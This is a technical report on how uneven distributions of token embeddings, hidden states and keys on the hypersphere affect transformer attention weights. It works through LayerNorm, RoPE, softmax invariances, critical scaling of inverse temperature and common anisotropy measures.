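# The uneven spread of token embeddings on the hypersphere and what it means for analysing attention

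## How attention compares vectors, and what a uniform sphere would look like

Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, turn a text into a list of vectors, one for each short piece of the text. Their central operation, attention, compares these vectors to set how much information passes between them. Mathematical work on attention often assumes that the vectors' directions are spread evenly over a sphere. Measurements on trained models mostly contradict this, finding that the vectors tend towards one side of the sphere, concentrate along a few directions, or form clusters. How much this unevenness matters depends on what attention computes from the vectors.

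### From a token to an attention weight

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's row in a large learned matrix, the embedding table, which has one row per vocabulary item. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) reports that this table has about 128,000 rows of 8,192 numbers in Llama 3 70B and about 262,000 rows of 5,376 numbers in Gemma 3 27B. Because there are so many more rows than dimensions, the rows can at best be nearly perpendicular to one another.

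The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the output of an attention step to the vector, then the output of a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The running total at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Two occurrences of the same word start from the same row of the embedding matrix, but their hidden states diverge when their contexts differ.

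Inside the attention step, the layer multiplies each hidden state $x_i$ by learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a query or key. The scaled dot product inside the exponential is the score. The softmax, the function that exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The output for token $i$ is the average of the values under these weights. In models that generate text, the sum runs only over token $i$ and the tokens before it.

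A layer runs several such comparisons, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and compares vectors with far fewer dimensions than the hidden state. GPT-3, the example in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), has 12,288-dimensional hidden states and 96 heads per layer, so each head compares 128-dimensional vectors.

Serret explains that attention divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to control the variance of the dot product. If the coordinates of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and the division brings it back to 1. These conditions are already a mild form of the even-spread assumption. If all keys share a direction, their mean is not 0, and if a few directions dominate, the coordinates are not independent with variance 1.

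Rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes it as the most common way to bring word order into the scores. The rotations preserve the vectors' lengths. Because queries and keys rotate by the same rule, the score depends on the two positions only through the difference between them, as the formula in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) shows.

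### Where the sphere comes from

Hidden states get longer as the layers add to them. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) passed a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that the lengths rose from layer to layer, steeply in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Most current models therefore normalise the hidden states just before each attention step.

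The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) describes the first two operations geometrically. Subtracting the average removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, and dividing by the standard deviation sets the length of what remains to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width of the hidden state. After these two steps, every vector lies on the same sphere, inside the hyperplane perpendicular to the all-ones direction.

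RMSNorm, the version in the Llama models, skips LayerNorm's mean subtraction and only rescales to length $\sqrt{d}$. Gupta and colleagues found that hidden states in models of both types have, on average, almost no component along the all-ones direction, so the two differ little in practice.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of each vector's own coordinates, not the average vector over many tokens. If all hidden states share a large component along any direction other than all-ones, that component therefore remains. The learned bias also adds the same vector to every token. Normalisation gives the vectors equal lengths but does not determine how their directions are distributed.

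The learned gain also stretches the sphere along its axes, so the final outputs lie on a hyperellipsoid (*Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, 2024). Analysts can fold the gain and bias into the next linear layer, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, which keeps the sphere exact and changes only what counts as $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Alternatively, they can check whether the stretching is small. *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) reports that the gains in ALBERT XLarge v2 are nearly constant, with mean 0.44 and standard deviation 0.008. That is only one model, though, and an unusual one, since it reuses the same parameters in every layer.

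Equal lengths also affect which keys can receive the highest score. The score is linear in the key, so a key inside the convex hull of the others (the region they enclose) cannot receive the highest score for any query. Brody and colleagues trained a four-layer model of width 8 without the rescaling and found that between 32% and 51% of the vectors entering each attention layer were unselectable in this sense, compared with none when they used rescaling. They expect the effect to fade in wide models, where a vector seldom falls inside the hull of the others.

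Queries and keys do not sit on a sphere, because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ stretch it again, but their lengths stay fairly even. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) compares the squared length of the longest key in a context with the average squared length and finds a mean ratio of 1.5 across trained models, which makes the longest key about 22% longer than typical. Randomly initialised models give about the same ratio, so the evenness comes from the normalisation and training preserves it. There are exceptions, such as one head of OPT-350m with a ratio of 26.

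If lengths hardly vary, the score reduces to a constant times the cosine of the angle between query and key:

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{|q_i|\,|k_j|}{\sqrt{d_k}}\cos\theta_{ij} \approx \beta \cos\theta_{ij}$$

The factor $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, and a larger value gives sharper attention. For queries and keys of length $\sqrt{d_k}$, $\beta$ equals $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is about 11 in a head of width 128. Geshkovski and colleagues simplify further by setting the query, key and value matrices to the identity, so that attention compares the hidden states directly. Much of the theory of attention on the sphere uses this simplified form.

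### Three objects under one name

The literature uses "token embedding" for at least three things. Serret uses it for a row of the embedding table. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, uses it for the hidden state, the vector that moves through the layers, and often just calls it the token. Other theories make their assumption directly about the keys.

*Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) is an example of how easily token embeddings can be conflated with the queries and keys computed from them. It assumes that the embeddings are uniformly distributed on a sphere, but the attention weights in the same theorem come from the queries and keys. Although the researchers add that in practice they normalise the embeddings to lie on the sphere, this does not make the distribution uniform.

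A finding about the embedding table need not hold for hidden states or keys. Many layers separate the table from a late hidden state. In GPT-3, each key is a projection of a hidden state from 12,288 dimensions to 128, and such a projection can suppress or magnify a direction that all hidden states share. Common words also appear thousands of times in a sample of hidden states from real text, whereas the table holds each vocabulary item once.

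Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, measured how evenly vectors are spread in the Pythia family of open language models. The input embedding tables were nearly even at every model size. The output tables, which turn the last hidden state into a score for each vocabulary item, were less even. In the middle layers of the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models, hidden states had a high average cosine with one another, which means that they leaned in a common direction. Whether "Pythia's embeddings" are uniform therefore depends on which of these vectors the term refers to.

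### The uniform distribution and its numbers

A random vector is uniform on the sphere if every direction is equally likely, so that rotating the sphere leaves the distribution unchanged. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives a method for drawing one, which is to sample each coordinate independently from a normal distribution and rescale the resulting vector to length one. Sampling the coordinates uniformly from an interval such as $[-1, 1]$ doesn't work, because a cube extends further towards its corners and too many vectors would point that way.

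Suppose two vectors are drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. We can rotate the sphere so that the first vector lies along the first axis, which makes their cosine the first coordinate of the second vector. That coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the cosine has mean 0. The squares of the second vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, so each averages $1/d$. The cosine therefore has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. *ABID* (Thordsen and Schubert, 2020) derives the full distribution, whose density at cosine $c$ is proportional to $(1-c^2)^{(d-3)/2}$. For large $d$, this is a narrow bell curve around zero.

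So in high dimension, two random vectors are almost perpendicular, but the largest cosine between any pair in a set grows with the size of the set. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) shows that among $n$ uniform vectors it grows roughly like $2\sqrt{\ln n / d}$. The last column below applies the paper's limit law, with its correction terms, to a text of 1,024 tokens.

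| Width $d$ | Example | Standard deviation of the cosine | Typical deviation from 90° | Largest cosine among 1,024 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | one GPT-3 head | 0.088 | 5.1° | about 0.4 |
| 768 | hidden state of a small model | 0.036 | 2.1° | about 0.17 |
| 4,096 | hidden state of Llama-3-8B | 0.016 | 0.9° | about 0.07 |
| 12,288 | hidden state of GPT-3 | 0.009 | 0.5° | about 0.04 |

How unusual a cosine is therefore depends on the width of the vectors. In a narrow head, chance alone would produce a best match of 0.4 between two keys, but a cosine of 0.4 between two hidden states of width 768 is eleven standard deviations from zero.

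Theorists like the uniform distribution because no direction is special. A proof can therefore rotate any vector to the pole, and the answer can depend only on quantities such as the width, the number of tokens and $\beta$. The tokens are also nearly perpendicular to each other, so interference between them is small and often exactly computable.

*Attention as Conditioning* (2025) treats a form of attention without the softmax as a memory that stores $n$ values under $n$ keys. Looking up a key returns its value plus an error, which is the sum of the other values, each multiplied by the cosine between its key and the one looked up. For independent uniform keys and values of length one, the average squared error is exactly $(n-1)/d_k$. With $d_k = 128$, the error is as large as the stored value once the memory holds 129 items. If the keys instead had a mean cosine of 0.5, the mean squared cosine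 would be at least 0.25 instead of $1/128$, and the predicted error would be at least 32 times too small.

Other results depend less on the assumption of uniformity. The construction in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) needs only bounds on how much the embeddings overlap. Random unit vectors satisfy these bounds, and so do sparse random binary vectors, though the latter require a total key width larger by one logarithmic factor.

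### Three ways to be uneven

Anisotropy usually means any departure from an equal spread over directions, but the term is loose. Machina and Mercer point out that even its opposite, isotropy, has two meanings in the literature. It sometimes refers to directions alone and sometimes to distances from the origin as well. To analyse attention, we need separate names for three kinds of departure.

A **common offset** is a non-zero mean vector shared by all the vectors. They are arranged like the ribs of a half-open umbrella, spread evenly around the shaft (the mean direction) but all tilted towards its tip. In high dimensions, if the mean cosine between pairs is 0.5 and the vectors are otherwise random, every vector is at about 45° to the shaft.

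**Unequal spread** means that the variance is concentrated in a few directions, even when the mean is zero or has been subtracted. For example, points scattered around the equator of a globe average to zero but hardly vary in the north–south direction. If vectors of width 768 spread evenly over only 20 directions, their cosines still average zero, but the standard deviation is 0.22 instead of 0.036.

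**Clumping** means that the local density varies over the sphere. Checks of mean and variance can miss it. For example, six equal, tight clumps, one at each end of three perpendicular axes, have mean zero and equal variance in every direction but are far from uniform.

Real vectors can combine these patterns. Mu and Viswanath observed in 2018, as *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) summarises, that trained word vectors share a dominant mean direction and also have a few strong components that encode word frequency more than meaning, so they show both a common offset and unequal spread. *Fractional neural attention for efficient multiscale sequence processing* (2025) plots the vectors that three pretrained models produced for one sentence, projected onto three dimensions. BERT's vectors formed clusters, while those of ALBERT and GPT-2 traced circles and spirals, a pattern that earlier work ties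 to token position. One sentence in three dimensions is only an illustration, but the vectors do not look evenly spread over a sphere.

Some researchers now include non-uniform vectors in their tests. *Query-Oblivious Coresets for Softmax Attention* (2026) tests its approximation method on keys drawn uniformly from the sphere and on keys drawn from eight clusters. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) compares word vectors with a uniform sample, and also with a random sample of matching covariance to reveal structure that unequal spread alone doesn't explain.

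All three departures can stand out in a histogram of cosines, but the softmax depends only on differences between the scores that one query gives to different keys. Adding the same amount to all of those scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, so a departure affects the weights only if it changes the differences.

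## Which kinds of unevenness change attention weights

Elementary algebra settles most cases. The calculations here are this report's own unless credited to a named paper, and they omit the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$ because it only rescales the queries.

### A vector shared by all keys or by all queries

Suppose that every key contains the same extra vector $m$. Query $q_i$ then gives key $j$ the score

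$$q_i\cdot(k_j+m) = q_i\cdot k_j + q_i\cdot m$$

The term $q_i\cdot m$ does not depend on $j$. After exponentiation it becomes a factor $e^{q_i\cdot m}$ in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

$$\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}\,e^{q_i\cdot m}}{\sum_l e^{q_i\cdot k_l}\,e^{q_i\cdot m}} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_l e^{q_i\cdot k_l}}$$

This holds whatever the length of $m$, so a set of keys with a mean cosine of 0.99 can produce exactly the same weights as a centred set whose cosines average zero.

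Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved that the key bias, a learned vector that many models add to every key, does not change attention weights. To test this, they overwrote the key biases in classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa-large with random numbers between −5 and 5. Accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, stayed at 0.9060. Overwriting the query biases in the same way cut it to 0.4101. They also trained GPT-2 from scratch, and the average test loss was 2.9251 with key biases and 2.9250 without them.

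*WildCat* (2026), a method for approximating attention with less computation, uses this cancellation. It subtracts the mean key from every key before approximating, because this leaves the exact weights unchanged. A model's output softmax works the same way, so centring the output embedding table leaves every predicted probability unchanged.

Now add a vector $s$ to every query instead:

$$(q_i+s)\cdot k_j = q_i\cdot k_j + s\cdot k_j$$

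The extra term now varies with $j$, so it doesn't cancel. For every query, the shared query vector $s$ multiplies the unnormalised weight of token $j$ by $e^{s\cdot k_j}$, which gives some keys a fixed advantage over others. If $s\cdot k_j$ is larger by 2 for one token than for another, every query's odds of attending to the first over the second are multiplied by $e^2$, about 7.4.

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) shows that adding $s$ to a query leaves the attention weights unchanged if and only if $s$ is perpendicular to every centred key $k_j-\bar k$, where $\bar k$ is the mean key. The paper studies activation steering, which adds a fixed vector inside a model to change its behaviour, and it applies this vector to the queries. In its data, fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens held 80% of a head's attention, and steering often drew weight away from them. Luo et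 al. then removed from the steering vector the directions in which the keys varied most. Removing directions that covered only 20% of the key variance eliminated most of the steering effect, and performance on unrelated tasks recovered. This fits the condition above, since a query offset can only change the weights through directions in which the keys differ.

A common offset in the hidden states shifts both the queries and the keys. For hidden states with mean $\bar x$, *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) gives the mean query as $W_Q\bar x+b_Q$ and the mean key as $W_K\bar x+b_K$, where $b_Q$ and $b_K$ are the biases. The shift in the keys cancels in the softmax, but the shift in the queries still affects the attention weights unless $W_Q$ suppresses $\bar x$ or maps it to a vector perpendicular to the centred keys. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the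 Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) notes that in layers without normalisation, a constant direction in the hidden states can replace a query bias.

Such offsets occur in trained models. Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* that keys and queries in Llama-3-8B form separate tight groups whose dot products are negative on average. The first token has an unusually short key, so its score is near zero and therefore above average. This makes it an attention sink, a token that draws much of the weight regardless of the text.

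### Rotation by position

RoPE breaks the cancellation for keys, because its position-dependent rotation acts on $m$ as well. Writing $R_{j-i}$ for the rotation that corresponds to the distance between the two tokens, the score becomes

$$q_i^\top R_{j-i}(k_j+m) = q_i^\top R_{j-i}k_j + q_i^\top R_{j-i}m$$

The last term now depends on $j$ through the distance, so a shared key vector acts as a preference for certain distances.

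The strength of this effect depends on which coordinate pairs $m$ lies in, because RoPE rotates some pairs faster than others. With the common base of 10,000 and a head of width 128, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, so an offset in that pair adds a term that repeats about every six tokens. The slowest pair turns by about 7° over 1,024 tokens, so an offset there still cancels almost completely.

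In the extreme case, all tokens in a text have the same hidden state, so their keys consist only of the shared vector. Without RoPE, attention would be spread evenly across them. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that a RoPE head can still give such tokens unequal weights based only on their positions.

*Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) studies a small vision model, a one-layer transformer that has to tell which of two objects is on the left. With RoPE, the difference between the two objects' scores includes the leftover term. This term depends only on the query, the key bias and the two positions, so it is the same whichever objects are present. If it is large enough, the head consistently gives more attention to the object on one side, even for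 pairs that never appeared together in training.

苏剑林 (2023), in *The Amazing Effect of the Bias Term*, tested the effect on text by training two models on sequences of 512 tokens, one with query and key biases and one without. Their token prediction accuracy was similar at that length (52.75% with biases and 52.37% without). At 4,096 tokens, the model with biases still reached 39.55%, while the other fell to 17.87%. According to a later note in the post, the gain at long lengths was unstable, so the results show that the biases can matter under RoPE, but not that they reliably help.

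In that post, the score expands into four terms when the queries have a bias $a$ and the keys a bias $b$. 苏剑林 expected the two mixed terms, each pairing a bias with an ordinary query or key, to be small, reasoning that queries and keys point in nearly uniform directions. In the one layer plotted, the term pairing $a$ with $b$ did dominate, and it decayed with distance. But the queries and keys in Llama-3-8B cluster, as described above, and in such a model the mixed terms need not average to zero.

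Wertheimer and colleagues connect RoPE's rotation to failures on long inputs. They note that without RoPE, softmax would make their off-centre groups of queries and keys equivalent to centred ones. With RoPE, the rotation gradually spreads the groups out, and beyond the training length the queries and keys start to overlap. Centring the keys of a RoPE model before the rotation therefore changes the attention weights.

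### A cone on the sphere

Take the simplified model with identity matrices, and suppose that the hidden states have length one and all lean towards a unit vector $u$ at the same angle:

$$x_i=\sqrt{c}\,u+\sqrt{1-c}\;y_i$$

Each $y_i$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $u$. The squared length of $x_i$ is $c+(1-c)=1$, as it should be. In the dot product of two such vectors, the cross terms vanish because $u\cdot y_i=0$, which leaves

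$$x_i\cdot x_j=c+(1-c)\,y_i\cdot y_j$$

If the $y_i$ are evenly spread, their cosines average zero, and $c$ is the mean cosine of the hidden states. Multiplying by the inverse temperature $\beta$ gives the score $\beta c+\beta(1-c)\,y_i\cdot y_j$. The term $\beta c$ is the same for every key, so the softmax removes it:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big(\beta(1-c)\,y_i\cdot y_j\big)}{\sum_l \exp\big(\beta(1-c)\,y_i\cdot y_l\big)}$$

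Attention over the cone at inverse temperature $\beta$ is therefore exactly attention over the $y_i$ at inverse temperature $\beta(1-c)$.

Attention weights become less sharp here because of normalisation. Every vector must have length one, so a large shared component leaves less length for the differences between tokens. The shared direction $u$ does not itself change the weights. Its presence in the keys adds the same amount to every score, which cancels in the softmax, and its presence in the query has no effect because $u$ is perpendicular to the directions in which the keys differ, the condition that Luo and colleagues give. Adding the same vector to every key after normalisation would also leave the weights unchanged.

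For a worked example, take hidden states of width 768, $\beta=10$ and a context of 1,000 tokens, one of which matches the query exactly. If the vectors are uniform on the sphere, the matching token contributes $e^{10}\approx 22{,}026$ to the softmax denominator. Each of the other 999 has a cosine near zero and contributes about $e^{\beta^2/2d}\approx 1.07$ on average, which adds up to 1,066. The match gets a weight of

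$$\frac{22{,}026}{22{,}026+1{,}066}\approx 0.95$$

With $c=0.5$, the effective inverse temperature is 5. The match contributes $e^5\approx 148$ and the other 999 tokens contribute about 1,015 in total, so the match's weight falls to 0.13. Raising $\beta$ to 20 restores the effective value to 10 and the weight to 0.95.

The same comparison shows how large $\beta$ has to be in general. Ignoring the small correction for chance cosines, the match contributes $e^{\beta(1-c)}$ and the other $n-1$ tokens contribute about one each. The match holds half of the weight when these are equal, which gives

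$$\beta\approx\frac{\log n}{1-c}$$

For 1,000 tokens this is 6.9 with uniform vectors, 13.8 with $c=0.5$ and 69 with $c=0.9$. For 100,000 tokens the three values are 11.5, 23 and 115. Giving the match 95% of the weight instead of half adds $\log 19\approx 2.9$ to the numerator.

In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved the corresponding result for vectors that all have the same cosine $\rho$ with one another. As the context grows, each token spreads its attention almost evenly over all the others if $\beta$ is below $\log n/(1-\rho)$, and attends only to itself if $\beta$ is above it. They also simulated the transition, building each vector from a shared random vector and an individual one, as in the cone above. The change was sharp and close to the predicted value in high dimension, but gradual in low dimension, where the cosines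 vary more from pair to pair.

The formula assumes that one match competes with many tokens that are all equally far from it. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, allow any set of scores instead. For each gap $t$, they count the number $N(t)$ of keys that score within $t$ of the best key, including the best one. The critical inverse temperature is the largest value of $\log N(t)/t$ over all gaps. In the cone, all the competitors have the same gap, $1-c$, which recovers $\log n/(1-c)$.

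Other score patterns give other growth rates, and the models Hayase and Karakida examined do not follow $\log n$. Qwen-7B-Chat, on inputs longer than those in its training, predicted text best when the factor grew roughly as $(\log n)^2$ to $(\log n)^{2.5}$. In a GPT-2-sized model that learned its own factor for each context length, the factor grew more like the square root of $\log n$. The $\log n/(1-c)$ condition is best read as showing how much a common offset raises the required factor when the embeddings are otherwise evenly spread.

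In practice, tokens in a cone also sit at different angles to its axis. If token $j$ has a component $h_j$ along $u$, the score contains the term $\beta h_i h_j$, which no longer cancels. At $\beta=10$ and $h_i=0.7$, a key whose $h_j$ is 0.1 higher than another's gains 0.7 in score, which roughly doubles its weight relative to the other key. Tokens near the axis therefore get more weight from every query. RoPE also breaks the identity, because rotation turns the constant $c$ into a term that varies with the distance between tokens in the sequence.

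### Unequal spread and the learned matrices

In a trained model, the query and key matrices can undo a good deal of unevenness. Let $z_i$ be evenly spread vectors and suppose that the actual hidden states are $x_i=Az_i$, where the invertible matrix $A$ stretches some directions and shrinks others. Take any head with matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that works on the $z_i$, and give a head that works on the $x_i$ the matrices $W_QA^{-1}$ and $W_KA^{-1}$. Then

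$$(W_QA^{-1}x_i)\cdot(W_KA^{-1}x_j)=(W_Qz_i)\cdot(W_Kz_j)$$

If hidden states are stretched by different amounts along different coordinates, the query and key matrices can undo the stretching and produce identical attention scores. For instance, if one coordinate varies a hundred times as much as the rest, the matrices can multiply it by one hundredth. They can also apply the same stretching to evenly spread hidden states, so the two kinds of hidden state allow exactly the same attention patterns. Measuring unequal spread in an embedding table or a hidden state is therefore not enough to tell how a trained head compares tokens.

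The spread of the keys alone does not determine the attention weights either. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) notes that the scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose therefore leaves every weight unchanged, though the keys may look much more or much less evenly spread afterwards. With RoPE, the rotation sits between query and key, so the matrix must also commute with the rotations. This in general restricts it to scaling and turning each coordinate pair.

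Absorption concerns what a head can compute, but whether training finds the right matrices is an empirical question. Restoring a nearly flat direction requires very large matrix entries, which weight decay, a training penalty on large entries, discourages. If $A$ removes a direction entirely, nothing can restore it.

There are also settings in which absorption fails or gives less than it seems to:

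- **Matrices fixed to the identity.** With nothing to adjust, unequal spread passes straight into the scores. Return to the example with 1,000 tokens and $\beta=10$, but let the vectors spread evenly over only 20 directions. The larger chance cosines raise the average contribution of a non-matching token from 1.07 to about 9.7, and the match gets a weight of about 0.7 instead of 0.95.
- **Low-rank heads.** A head whose queries and keys are narrower than the hidden states can still absorb $A$, because $W_QA^{-1}$ has the same shape as $W_Q$. What it cannot do is reproduce the full dot product $z_i\cdot z_j$. Absorption therefore does not turn a narrow head into the identity-matrix model that many theorems assume, and this would be true for perfectly even data as well.
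- **Normalisation after the distortion.** Suppose that the model stretches the vectors first and then rescales each one to length one, so that $x_j=Az_j/|Az_j|$. The divisor differs from token to token, and no fixed matrix can undo it. On the query side it only changes the sharpness for that query. On the key side it changes the comparison between keys.

The size of the normalisation effect depends on how concentrated the variance is. If nearly all the variance is spread evenly over 20 directions, the lengths $|Az_j|$ vary by about 16% (one standard deviation) around their mean. With 200 directions they vary by about 5%, so treating the distortion as absorbed is a reasonable approximation.

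A common offset before normalisation produces the cone described above, and the learned matrices can compensate for that too. Doubling the length of all queries doubles $\beta$, which is enough to compensate for $c=0.5$. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this freedom to simplify the general case. For hidden states on the sphere, it folds both matrices into a single vector, $W_K^\top W_Q x$, whose direction serves as the query and whose length multiplies $\beta$. The attention weights then depend on how many hidden states lie close to that direction.

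### Clumping

If $m$ tokens have identical keys, they receive equal scores from every query, and therefore equal weights. Since all weights add up to one, none of the $m$ tokens can get more than $1/m$. A larger $\beta$ doesn't raise this limit, because it multiplies equal scores by the same number. Hayase and Karakida prove the same bound for ties at the top score. In the trained models that they sampled, between 3% and 9% of queries had an exact tie for the highest score, to numerical precision.

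In the uniform example with $\beta=10$, replacing the single match with ten copies gives each copy a weight of about 0.1, and together they get more than 99% of the total. Learned matrices can't separate the copies, because equal hidden states have equal keys under any $W_K$. RoPE can separate them, but only by position.

A head can tell near-copies apart, but the inverse temperature $\beta$ it needs grows quickly as they get closer. If the best key in a clump of $m$ tokens leads the others in the clump by $\delta$ and the rest of an $n$-token context by a larger gap $\tau$, Hayase and Karakida's rule gives the critical inverse temperature as the larger of $\log m/\delta$ and $\log n/\tau$. For ten tokens at 5° from one another, $\delta=1-\cos 5^\circ\approx 0.0038$. If the other tokens in a 1,000-token context are perpendicular to the clump, separating the clump from them takes a $\beta$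 of about 7, but picking out one of its members takes about 600. Between these values, the head attends to the clump without picking out one member. A learned matrix that magnifies the small differences inside the clump can lower the $\beta$ needed to pick out a member, provided that the differences exist.

Dividing attention weight among tokens affects the head's output only if their values differ. Tokens with equal hidden states have equal values, so the output is the same as if one token had received their combined weight. The $m$ copies contribute $m\,e^{\text{score}}=e^{\text{score}+\log m}$ to the softmax, so they act like a single token whose score is higher by $\log m$.

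This bonus can outweigh a better match elsewhere. Suppose a lone token matches the query exactly, while 500 near-identical tokens each have a cosine of 0.8 with the query. At $\beta=10$, the lone token scores $10\times 0.2=2$ higher than each of the others, but the clump gains $\log 500\approx 6.2$ from its size. The lone token gets about 1.5% of the weight. Its weight equals the clump's total only at $\beta\approx 31$.

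Bruno and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for random keys. They hold the dimension fixed, let the number of keys $n$ grow, and find the critical $\beta$ at which attention begins to single out the keys nearest a query. This threshold depends on how densely the keys lie around the query, not on the overall shape of their distribution, so a clump far from the query does not affect it. For uniform keys, the critical $\beta$ grows as $n^{2/(d-1)}$. If the keys instead fill a smooth surface of lower dimension that passes through the query, the smaller dimension replaces $d$. By that formula, a context a thousand times longer raises the critical $\beta$ by about 2% when $d=768$, but roughly doubles it when the keys occupy a sphere in 20 dimensions.

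### Departures, effects and remedies

| Departure | Effect on the attention weights | Remedy in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Same vector added to all keys, no RoPE | None | Subtract the mean key or ignore it |
| Same vector added to all keys, with RoPE | A preference that depends on distance | Keep the vector and rotate it with the keys |
| Same vector $s$ added to all queries | A fixed preference for keys with large $s\cdot k_j$ | Keep $s\cdot k_j$ as a bias for each token, unless $s$ is perpendicular to the centred keys |
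| Cone of unit vectors serving as both queries and keys | Same as for the centred directions at lower sharpness | Replace $\beta$ by $\beta(1-c)$ |
| Unequal spread, learned matrices | None that the matrices cannot undo, if no normalisation follows the distortion | Fold the distortion into $W_Q$ and $W_K$ |
| Unequal spread, matrices fixed to the identity | Larger chance cosines and a weaker best match | Use the measured distribution of cosines instead of the uniform one |
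| Clump of $m$ identical tokens | At most $1/m$ for each token | Treat the clump as one token with its score raised by $\log m$ |

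## How unevenness is measured and what each measure misses

Correcting an analysis for an offset, an unequal spread or a clump requires an estimate of its size. Researchers usually summarise a set of vectors in a single index, and each common index responds to some departures but not others. Three invented clouds of unit vectors in 768 dimensions show the differences:

- **The uniform cloud** covers the sphere evenly.
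- **The cone** has a common offset but is otherwise even. Every vector lies at 45° to one shared direction, so the mean cosine is 0.5.
- **The two clumps** sit at opposite ends of one axis. Each holds half of the vectors, all about 6° from the clump's centre.

The values below assume so many vectors that sampling error disappears.

### Mean cosine

The mean cosine averages over all pairs of $n$ vectors, each first rescaled to a unit vector $\hat x_i$. Machina and Mercer rearrange it so that a computer needs only the sum of the unit vectors:

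$$c=\frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i\ne j}\hat x_i\cdot\hat x_j=\frac{\left|\sum_i \hat x_i\right|^2-n}{n^2-n}$$

For large $n$, the mean cosine is the squared length of the average unit vector, so it measures only the common offset. It is 0 for the uniform cloud and 0.5 for the cone. It is also 0 for the two clumps, because they are opposite each other and cancel. *Reliable Measures of Spread in High Dimensional Latent Spaces* (Marbut, McKinney-Bock and Wheeler, 2022) found the same on synthetic data. In 100 dimensions, clusters placed symmetrically around the origin had a mean cosine of 0.0007, the same as an evenly filled ball.

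Many studies estimate $c$ from a sample of pairs. In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) got much lower values for hidden states than earlier studies had. They suspected sampling noise, because some of those studies used only 1,000 pairs. But a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error over 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03. A gap much larger than that needs another explanation, such as a different choice of text or tokens.

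### The partition-function score

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, modelled text as a process in which a context vector $q$ produces word $w$ with probability proportional to $\exp(q\cdot v_w)$, where $v_w$ is the word's vector. The probabilities add up to one after division by

$$Z(q)=\sum_w \exp(q\cdot v_w)$$

This is the denominator of a softmax, with $q$ as the query. Arora and colleagues proved that if the word vectors have evenly spread directions and bounded lengths, $Z(q)$ is nearly the same for almost every $q$. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, turned this property into a score, the smallest value of $Z$ divided by the largest:

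$$I=\frac{\min_{|q|=1}Z(q)}{\max_{|q|=1}Z(q)}$$

A score of 1 means the vectors are spread perfectly evenly. Searching every direction is impossible, so the search covers only the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$, where the rows of $X$ are the word vectors.

For short vectors $q$, $Z(q)/n$ is approximately $1+q\cdot\mu+\tfrac12 q^\top M q$, where $\mu$ is the mean vector and $M$ is the second-moment matrix, the average of $xx^\top$. The score therefore depends on both the offset and the spread, and a low value could come from either. With the eigenvector shortcut, the cone scores 0.49 and the two clumps score 0.65, so the clumps rank as more even. An exhaustive search would give the cone 0.24, because it would also cover the direction opposite to the offset.

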